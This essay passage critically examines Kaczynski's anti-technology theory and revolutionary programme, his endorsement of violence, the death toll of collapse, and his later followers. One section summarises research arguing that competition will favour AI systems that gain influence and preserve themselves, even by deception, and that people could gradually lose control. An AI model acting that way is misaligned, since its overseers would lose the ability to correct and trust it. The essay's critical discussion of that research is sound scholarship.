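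He answers that bodies are the product of an enormous number of trials. A lineage that reaches its Nth generation has passed tests of survival over one generation, two generations, and so on up to N − 1. Mammals come from lineages that have passed millions of such tests, and most mammal species have had millions of individuals in each generation. Contenders for world power would number only "in the dozens, or possibly in the hundreds". A single failure among them could also bring down the rest, so the trials would end long before selection could produce anything like the mechanisms that keep a body's cells in order.

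This answers the objection well, but it raises a problem for the rest of the theory. In Appendix Two, Kaczynski argues that governments are less efficient than private firms because there are only about two hundred sovereign states and they rarely cease to exist, so selection among them is weak. He then needs to explain why selection too weak to make states efficient or farsighted would be strong enough to make them reckless.

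The best reply is that selection for recklessness works faster than selection for foresight. The reckless kingdom needs only one war to remove its prudent neighbour. Selection for foresight takes many lifetimes and many separate regions, some of which must collapse while others survive and spread. In a world with a few global powers, reckless powers can remove prudent ones repeatedly, but there may be only one chance for collapse to select for foresight. Those powers also grew out of earlier competition among many smaller organisations, which may have made them short-sighted.

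I think this reply would save Proposition 2 as a tendency, but it doesn't make recklessness inevitable.

Kaczynski's argument depends on short-term competition eliminating prudent organisations, and among states that competition has become much less severe. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal found in *State Death* (2007) that conquest almost stopped eliminating states after 1945. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and still exists. Kaczynski could fairly answer that his theory concerns which organisations dominate, and Costa Rica is not a great power.

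Even then, much depends on the strength a kingdom gives up by showing restraint. If the prudent kingdom had cleared 75 percent of its land, it would have had 3,750 soldiers against 4,000, and good walls could have made up the difference. An alliance of three of the original prudent kingdoms could have fielded 6,000. Each ally would have been tempted to clear extra land in secret, but villages and states have sometimes kept such temptations under control. People can also copy a sensible practice or think of one in advance, without waiting for selection to produce it. Kaczynski's reasons for discounting this come from Chapter One, so the argument of Chapter Two depends on that chapter.

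The theory is also hard to test against the past. Skrbina suggested that a small island might serve as a model of the Earth, and Kaczynski discusses Tikopia, a Pacific island of 1.8 square miles with about 1,300 people. The islanders ruined its ecology in their first 800 years there, then changed how they produced food and avoided economic collapse for the next 2,000. Kaczynski says that Tikopia is not a counterexample because it was neither complex nor tightly coupled, and had no advanced technology. That may be right, but the only society that has ever met all his conditions is the present one, which has not yet collapsed.

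### The Fermi paradox

Kaczynski thinks his theory could explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why astronomers have found no radio signals from other civilisations. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil had rejected the idea that civilisations destroy themselves soon after inventing radio, because he could not believe that every one of a large number had done so. Kaczynski replies that this would be a good objection if self-destruction were a matter of chance, but not if the same process operates in every technological civilisation.

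His reply is sound, but the silence is weak evidence for his theory. He himself calls the estimate of billions of civilisations "wildly overoptimistic", and if there were never many, the silence needs little explanation. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, similarly finds a substantial chance that we are alone in the observable universe, given how little anyone knows about the origin of life and intelligence.

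### What would become of people

In the last part of the chapter, Kaczynski supposes that he is wrong and the technological system survives. He then asks whether it could give the "techies" the immortality many of them expect, by preserving the human body, merging people with machines, or copying minds from brains into computers ("uploading"). He doubts that an upload would ever be accurate enough to count as the same mind, but he grants for the sake of argument that all three will become possible.

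Kaczynski objects that organisations won't necessarily look after everyone just because they could. He says the world could already feed, house and protect everybody, but its leading organisations have other priorities. He expects them to look after people only as long as people are useful. People are expensive to maintain because they need food, housing, education, entertainment and medical care, and they spend much of their time asleep.

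Governments and companies support many people who can't work, including the old, the severely disabled and prisoners serving life sentences. Kaczynski says this is because organisations still need the majority, who feel compassion for others and would resent a system that might one day discard them too. He thinks this protection will disappear once machines can do everything that matters, and that organisations will then eliminate people in stages to reduce the risk of rebellion. He sees early signs of this in cuts to pensions and benefits in America and Europe, but these are weak evidence because governments have cut and expanded benefits many times for other reasons.

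Machines would only have to be better than people at the technical decisions that help an organisation survive and grow. They could be hopeless at art, conversation and tact, because an organisation with no people in it would not need those skills.

Kaczynski thinks merging with machines would only delay the outcome. An organisation would replace a hybrid's biological parts as soon as cheaper artificial ones were available, and would remove love, compassion and the desire for freedom wherever they got in the way. Uploaded minds would have to change in the same way to stay useful, until they had nothing in common with human minds. He adds that only a tiny percentage of species that have ever lived have living descendants, so any particular techie has only a minute chance of surviving indefinitely.

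The comparison with species is poor, because the fact that most lineages end is little evidence of how long a protected individual might live. The point about usefulness is much stronger, though it again depends on how intense the competition is. If machines made an economy vastly richer, supporting the existing population might take only a small part of its output. A government under little pressure could easily afford this, but one fighting for survival might not. People might also keep legal control of the machines. Kaczynski's only reason for thinking they would lose it is that organisations which served their human owners would be at a disadvantage.

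### Kurzweil, Kelly and "Technianity"

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil argued that the power of computers per dollar grows exponentially, and predicted machines with human-level intelligence by 2029. He expected the Singularity, a period of change so rapid that it would transform human life, by 2045. He thought people would share in the progress by gradually adding artificial parts to their own brains, rather than compete with machines from the outside. He also gave a chapter to the dangers, including engineered viruses and self-replicating machines, and called for heavy investment in defences.

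Kaczynski agrees with more of this than his mockery suggests. He accepts that technological change accelerates, that forecasters overlook this, and that technology may one day keep a body alive indefinitely. But he finds no evidence for Kurzweil's expectations about society, such as that anyone would pay to keep people alive for centuries. He quotes Kurzweil's promise that "[w]e will be able to live as long as we want" and dismisses Kurzweil's admissions of uncertainty as attempts to placate sceptics.

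He is harsher about Kelly, who calls all human technology "the technium" and whose prose he finds nearly meaningless. Kelly had taken Kaczynski more seriously. In *What Technology Wants* (2010), Kelly agreed that technology behaves like a system with its own momentum, but argued that it gives people more choices and that most people prefer it to the alternative.

Kaczynski calls the techies' beliefs "Technianity", a religion in the making. The Singularity corresponds to Judgement Day, the technological utopia to the Kingdom of God, and the techies to the Elect, who will have eternal life. Because such movements tend to arise in times of crisis, he suspects that the techies' optimism conceals anxiety about the future. Kurzweil had denied that he arrived at his views by looking for a substitute for religion. Kaczynski replies that St Paul was not looking for one either. Even if Kaczynski is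 right about the techies' motives, their forecasts could be true. A similar diagnosis could also apply to him, since he foresaw a worldwide cataclysm and put his hopes in a small, dedicated minority.

### His forecast and AI in late 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof ran to 17 million lines of computer-checkable code and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day. Sagar (2026), in *Ted Kaczynski's deadly rationalism*, reports that a letter by Kaczynski then went viral for predicting that AI would end human-centred mathematics. Sagar gives no date, recipient or quotation for the letter, so it is impossible to judge how farsighted it was.

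In a note to Chapter Two of "Anti-Tech Revolution", Kaczynski had "little doubt" that enough money and time would produce machines with greater general intelligence than people. But he seriously doubted that the leading organisations would ever need such machines, and therefore that they would pay to develop them. He seems to have been wrong about that, since several of the world's richest companies are now competing to build general-purpose AI.

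His distinction between technical decisions and everything else has held up better. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the proof to extend to anything that people can definitely test, including the improvement of AI itself. *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep* (Thompson, 2026) reports that after OpenAI published a large batch of results in October, the Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin said, "They have annihilated my field of research". In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) wants mathematicians to keep deciding which mathematics is worth doing. Kaczynski would probably have said that organisations can survive without anyone making that choice. But people still run companies and states, which is very different from proving theorems.

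### Similar worries without his remedy

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made a related argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He expects companies and armies to hand more decisions to AI because those that hold back will fall behind. He argues that selection will then favour AI systems that are good at gaining influence and preserving themselves, even by deception. His version avoids one difficulty in Kaczynski's, that selection has little to act on among two hundred states, because developers can make millions of copies of an AI system and replace old versions within months. Hendrycks proposes countering this pressure by designing AI systems with better motives, limiting what they can do, and building institutions that reward cooperation.

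Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, come closer to Kaczynski's point about usefulness. They argue that economies and states serve people partly because they depend on human workers, consumers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, people could gradually lose their influence without any machine rebelling. Voting might not protect them, because those who control the AI could use the wealth it produces and its persuasive power to shape the laws.

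Kaczynski raised an early version of this worry in the manifesto, where he wrote that people might drift into such dependence on machines that they would have no practical choice but to accept the machines' decisions. Kurzweil reprinted the passage in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), where Bill Joy read it. Joy, who is quoted in the publisher's material for the Feral House edition of *Technological Slavery*, "saw some merit in the reasoning" and showed the passage to friends to see how they reacted when they learned who had written it.

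Kulveit and colleagues recommend measuring how much influence people still have, limiting how much of it AI systems can gain, and strengthening democratic control. Kaczynski would have expected competition to defeat all these measures and those Hendrycks proposes. Both papers treat competition as a danger to work against, whereas he took it as a reason to bring the whole system down.

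## What did Kaczynski want a movement to do, and what has followed?

Kaczynski wanted a revolutionary movement to make the technological system collapse completely, everywhere, and soon. In Chapter Three of *Anti-Tech Revolution*, "How to Transform a Society: Errors to Avoid", he tries to explain from history why radical movements fail, and in Chapter Four he applies the explanation to a movement against technology. In the preface, he complains that for readers who agree with him but do nothing, anti-technology books, including his own, are "merely a kind of therapy".

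### Why movements fail

Chapter Three starts from four postulates:

1. A movement cannot change a society by pursuing vague or abstract goals.
2. Preaching alone does not change people's behaviour in any important and lasting way, except perhaps in a very small minority.
3. Radical movements tend to attract sincere people with other goals, who may blur or pervert the movement's original aims.
4. Every radical movement that gains great power becomes corrupt, at the latest when its original leaders are dead or politically inactive. By "corrupt" he means that its members mainly seek money, status and careers.

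He derives five rules from these. A movement should choose one clear, concrete objective. Achieving it should change society irreversibly, so that nobody has to stay faithful to the cause afterwards. A small minority must organise for action and not just spread ideas. The movement should keep out unsuitable recruits. Once it is strong enough to achieve its objective, it should do so quickly, before power corrupts it.

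Early Christianity is one of his main examples. The first Christians sold their land and houses and shared the money, but by the early second century some Christians were rich and neglected the poor. The Church forbade lending at interest, but Christians were breaking the ban by the middle of the third century, and the Church eventually abandoned it because it hindered economic development. Kaczynski concludes that each society reinterpreted Christian teaching to suit itself, and that the teaching had little effect on how most people behaved. He adds that the clergy became more corrupt as the Church became more powerful.

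The decline Kaczynski describes is real, but he sets a high standard for preaching if it only counts as effective when a whole society obeys. Christian emperors outlawed infanticide and eventually suppressed gladiatorial shows, both of which Christian writers had attacked for generations. He could reply that these changes took laws as well as preaching, but the emperors might not have passed the laws without it.

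Ireland is Kaczynski's best example of what a small minority with one concrete aim can achieve. Daniel O'Connell campaigned to repeal the laws that kept Catholics out of Parliament and high office, and he succeeded in 1829, after about six years. In 1840 he founded another well-disciplined movement to restore an Irish parliament, but it failed. Later nationalists wanted complete independence. Hardly anyone supported them after their failed rising in 1867, but they kept to their aim, and between 1916 and 1921 they won over most of the population. They had also hoped to preserve the Irish language and culture, but Kaczynski thinks they had little success with this much vaguer aim.

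Kaczynski admits that a movement with vague aims can succeed if a historical trend favours it, and he explains the progress of feminism since the 1920s this way. He says no such trend favoured Irish independence. But Norway, Finland, Poland and Czechoslovakia all became independent between 1905 and 1918, and the British Parliament passed a law for Irish self-government in 1914. A movement against technology would oppose one of the strongest trends in history, and O'Connell's second campaign shows that a clear aim and good organisation may not be enough.

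Kaczynski also hand-picked his cases. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan more systematically compared 323 campaigns against governments and occupying powers between 1900 and 2006. They found that nonviolent campaigns succeeded about twice as often as violent ones. None of those campaigns tried to end industry, so they provide little evidence about how the movement Kaczynski wanted could succeed.

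### The aim, and what he wrote about violence

The Norwegian philosopher Ole Martin Moen explains in *The Unabomber's Ethics* (2019) that Kaczynski thought collapse a better objective than socialism because it was simple, anyone could tell whether the movement had achieved it, and nobody could undo it. Kaczynski says very little about what should come afterwards. In the preface to the second edition, he accepts that the book may seem nihilistic and promises to discuss wild nature in the planned second volume of *Technological Slavery*.

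Kaczynski wrote in the manifesto that the revolution "may or may not make use of violence" and that people should destroy factories and burn technical books. He explained his own bombings by saying that "we've had to kill people" to get his message before the public.

*Anti-Tech Revolution* is no milder about violence. In Chapter Three, Kaczynski discusses illegal movements in terms of the people they attract, and he describes the Irish nationalists' terrorism simply as something that worked. Moen quotes him as wanting revolutionaries without "scruples" who would not be stopped even by the risk of nuclear war. Kaczynski gives Christian martyrs and Islamist suicide bombers as examples of the commitment he wants. A reader could accept his theory of history and stay within the law, but he did not ask his followers to rule out killing.

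### Can anyone plan a revolution if nobody can steer a society?

John Jacobi, the former associate who found Chapter One irrefutable, thought that it ruled out the plan in the second half of the book. He accepted most of Kaczynski's account of why movements go wrong, but called the chapter on this "at times naïve" for supposing that a set of rules could prevent it. A revolutionary movement is itself a complex system. For the plan to work, its members would have to put aside their own interests, turn abstract rules into an organisation, keep it faithful for years, and then recognise the right moment and act on it. Jacobi thought this could happen, but that no one could plan it.

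Kaczynski answers that destroying a society is easier than building one. In the manifesto he pointed out that most revolutions try to do both. The French and Russian revolutionaries failed to create the societies they dreamed of but did destroy the old ones, and Kaczynski wanted only to destroy. Failure is also easier to predict than success. Anyone can predict that an engine without oil will seize up, even without knowing which part will fail first, but designing a good engine takes detailed knowledge of every part. Kaczynski also accepts that nobody can foresee when an opportunity will come, so a movement would mostly have to respond to events.

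This answers the charge of outright contradiction well, but his programme requires much more than breaking something. The collapse would have to spread around the world without setting off a nuclear war, the survivors would have to fail to rebuild, and the result would have to be better than whatever would have happened otherwise. Expecting all this means forecasting the long-term effects of a deliberate intervention in a society, which he argues in Chapter One that nobody can do reliably.

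### Would technology come back?

Kaczynski's second chapter creates another difficulty for his plan. If competition rewards whoever has more power, the first group to rebuild its industry after a collapse should defeat its neighbours, just as the reckless kingdoms do in his hypothetical forest.

In the manifesto, Kaczynski considered whether technology would return. As in his letters, he distinguished tools that a village can maintain from technology that needs large organisations. After the fall of Rome, people still built water wheels, but the aqueducts fell into disrepair and the methods of building Roman roads were lost. A modern factory needs machines made by other factories, so he thought that rebuilding industry would take centuries. He added that Europe, the Islamic world, India and the Far East were about equally advanced in the late Middle Ages, and only Europe went on to develop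 rapidly. He conceded that industry might return eventually, but he saw no use in worrying about events 500 or 1,000 years away.

Jacobi estimated that rebuilding would take from several decades to several hundred years, depending on the damage. The lower figure is plausible. Kaczynski expected water wheels and steelworking to survive, and Britain had little more than that when it began to industrialise in the eighteenth century. Survivors would also know what was possible, and would have books and plenty of scrap metal. But miners have already taken much of the coal and ore that was easiest to reach.

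A country can recover quickly from a partial breakdown. Russia's industrial output fell by more than two thirds between 1913 and 1921, through war, revolution and civil war, but by 1926 it was above the pre-war level. Kaczynski could fairly reply that the rest of the world still had its factories, which is why he wanted the collapse to be worldwide. Moen points out how demanding that is. By Kaczynski's own reasoning, any country that kept its technology would gain an advantage over the others. Kaczynski expected a sudden halt in the United States to disrupt the whole world economy and give revolutionaries elsewhere a chance, but a country with a disrupted economy can still have power stations, engineers and an army.

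His concession about the distant future also undermines his second rule, which requires an irreversible result. Chapter Two implies that if industry returns after several centuries, the same competition will begin again and end in the same disaster. A revolution would then have caused enormous harm and only postponed the disaster.

### Moen's objections

Moen accepts Kaczynski's claims that technological change has effects nobody can foresee, and that individuals and groups have an incentive to adopt new technologies before anyone can regulate them properly. He notes that defenders of human enhancement share some of these worries. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has warned that artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity, and Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu have argued that technology gives people powers their evolved psychology cannot handle safely. They want research on these risks,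 stronger institutions and more international cooperation.

Moen mainly objects that Kaczynski counts the harms of technology and leaves out the benefits. Average life expectancy at birth has more than doubled since the late eighteenth century, thanks partly to fertilisers, sewers, clean water, antibiotics and vaccines. Kaczynski wrote in the manifesto that a primitive man could accept the risk of disease "stoically", because disease is nobody's fault. Moen asks why a modern office worker couldn't be just as stoical about bureaucracy. He thinks Kaczynski considers a problem much worse when technology causes it, and never defends this double standard.

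Kaczynski drew the distinction because he thought being at the mercy of other people's decisions was more degrading than being at the mercy of nature. But this doesn't explain why a parent should find a child's death easier to bear when no institution caused it. It also makes his conclusion depend on a ranking of values that most people don't share.

Moen is less convincing when he says that Kaczynski offers no support for his belief that industrial society must end in either extinction or a comfortable captivity like that of *Brave New World*. Chapter Two of *Anti-Tech Revolution* argues for extinction at length, and Moen barely discusses it. But Moen is right that such a confident forecast fits badly with Kaczynski's view that no society can predict its own behaviour over a long period.

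### How many people would die?

Kaczynski admitted in the manifesto that many people would die if the system broke down suddenly, because the world could not feed its population without advanced technology. The deaths would probably number in the billions. Jan Willem Erisman and colleagues estimated in *How a Century of Ammonia Synthesis Changed the World* (2008) that food grown with synthetic nitrogen fertiliser supported nearly half of humanity. If the share is similar today, about four billion people depend on a single industrial process for food, not counting those who need modern transport, water treatment or medicine to stay alive.

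His reply was that a later breakdown would kill even more people, so hastening the end might save lives. Suppose that a deliberate collapse would kill D people, and that waiting carries a probability p of a later collapse that would kill L people. Counting only deaths, the deliberate collapse is better only if

D < p × L.

If D is four billion, p has to be above one half if the later collapse would kill all eight billion people now alive, and above two thirds if it would kill six billion. These figures also assume that the revolution works, that collapse now would prevent the later one, and that nobody can reduce p in a less deadly way.

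Someone who gives great weight to future generations could accept a much lower p, since extinction would prevent all of them from being born. But that person would also have to worry far more that the revolution itself might cause extinction, for example through the nuclear war that Kaczynski told revolutionaries not to fear. They would also find any safer way of reducing the risk even more attractive.

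Kaczynski was nearly certain that disaster is coming, which would make p close to one, but his certainty rests on propositions he said he could not prove. His argument from dignity doesn't depend on these numbers. People may decide for themselves that dignity matters more than a long life, but he proposed to make that decision for billions of others.

### Followers, readers and researchers

The earliest organised followers Jacobi describes are the *indomitistas*, a small circle in Spain that worked openly with Kaczynski and followed his most important recommendations almost exactly. Eco-extremists in Mexico then took up much of the circle's theory, though the circle had not planned this. The best-known Mexican group sent a parcel bomb that injured two professors near Mexico City in 2011, five years before *Anti-Tech Revolution* appeared. Jacobi, who expected Kaczynski to be "no Lenin to history",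 uses the episode to show that even a very clear doctrine doesn't determine what its readers do with it.

The two later books have most clearly influenced Anti-Tech Resistance, a group founded in France in 2022. It recommends both and has published articles on Kaczynski's concept of self-propagating systems and on his postulates and rules. The group wants to end the technological system but describes itself as above-ground, and its known activities are workshops, conferences, demonstrations and disruptive protests. In November 2024 its members blockaded a cybersecurity conference in Rennes, and in February 2025 they interrupted a meeting in Paris that was itself critical of AI. Left-wing and environmental groups in France have called it reactionary.

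Luigi Mangione read Kaczynski's manifesto, "Industrial Society and Its Future", but there is no public evidence that either book influenced him. Mangione, who was charged with killing Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, in New York on 4 December 2024, had reviewed the manifesto on Goodreads that January. He called Kaczynski "rightfully imprisoned" but also an "extreme political revolutionary". Sagar reports that Mangione, in his private journals, criticised the bombings as indiscriminate and likely to alienate ordinary people. He had clearly thought about Kaczynski's example, but his stated grievance was against health insurance, and Sagar accepts that we will probably never know how much Kaczynski directly influenced him.

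Mangione pleaded guilty on 14 August 2026 to two federal stalking charges over the killing. Gibbs (2026), in *Luigi Mangione faces deadline exactly two years after Brian Thompson shot*, reports that he is due to be sentenced on 18 December and could receive life imprisonment. A judge had ruled out the death penalty in January by dismissing two other charges. He also faces a murder charge in New York state court. Miller (2026), in *Luigi Mangione returns to court this month*, reports that his lawyers want the state case dismissed, arguing that it would punish him twice for the same event, and that a hearing is set for 10 December. State prosecutors replied in October that the murder charge "has nothing to do" with the stalking charges, according to Scannell, del Valle and Brown (2026) in *State prosecutors argue Luigi Mangione’s ‘different crimes’ mean double jeopardy doesn’t apply*.

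Researchers on extremism paid more attention to Kaczynski in 2026 as hostility to AI grew. In *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (Global Network on Extremism and Technology, 2026), Jordyn Abrams calls him the "ideological forefather" of modern anti-technology extremism. She separates extremists whose sole aim is to destroy industry or AI from those who add hostility to technology to another cause, such as eco-fascism. She also cites a study that found an association between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. The association doesn't show that the fear causes the support, and far more people express support for violence in surveys than commit it.

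Abrams says that legitimate grievances about technology drive much of the hostility to it. Most people with these grievances have no connection with Kaczynski, and many campaign for laws and institutions that he thought useless. The AI industry may also be adding to the hostility. In *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, Combs (2026) reports a warning that describing AI as both inevitable and disruptive can make people desperate.
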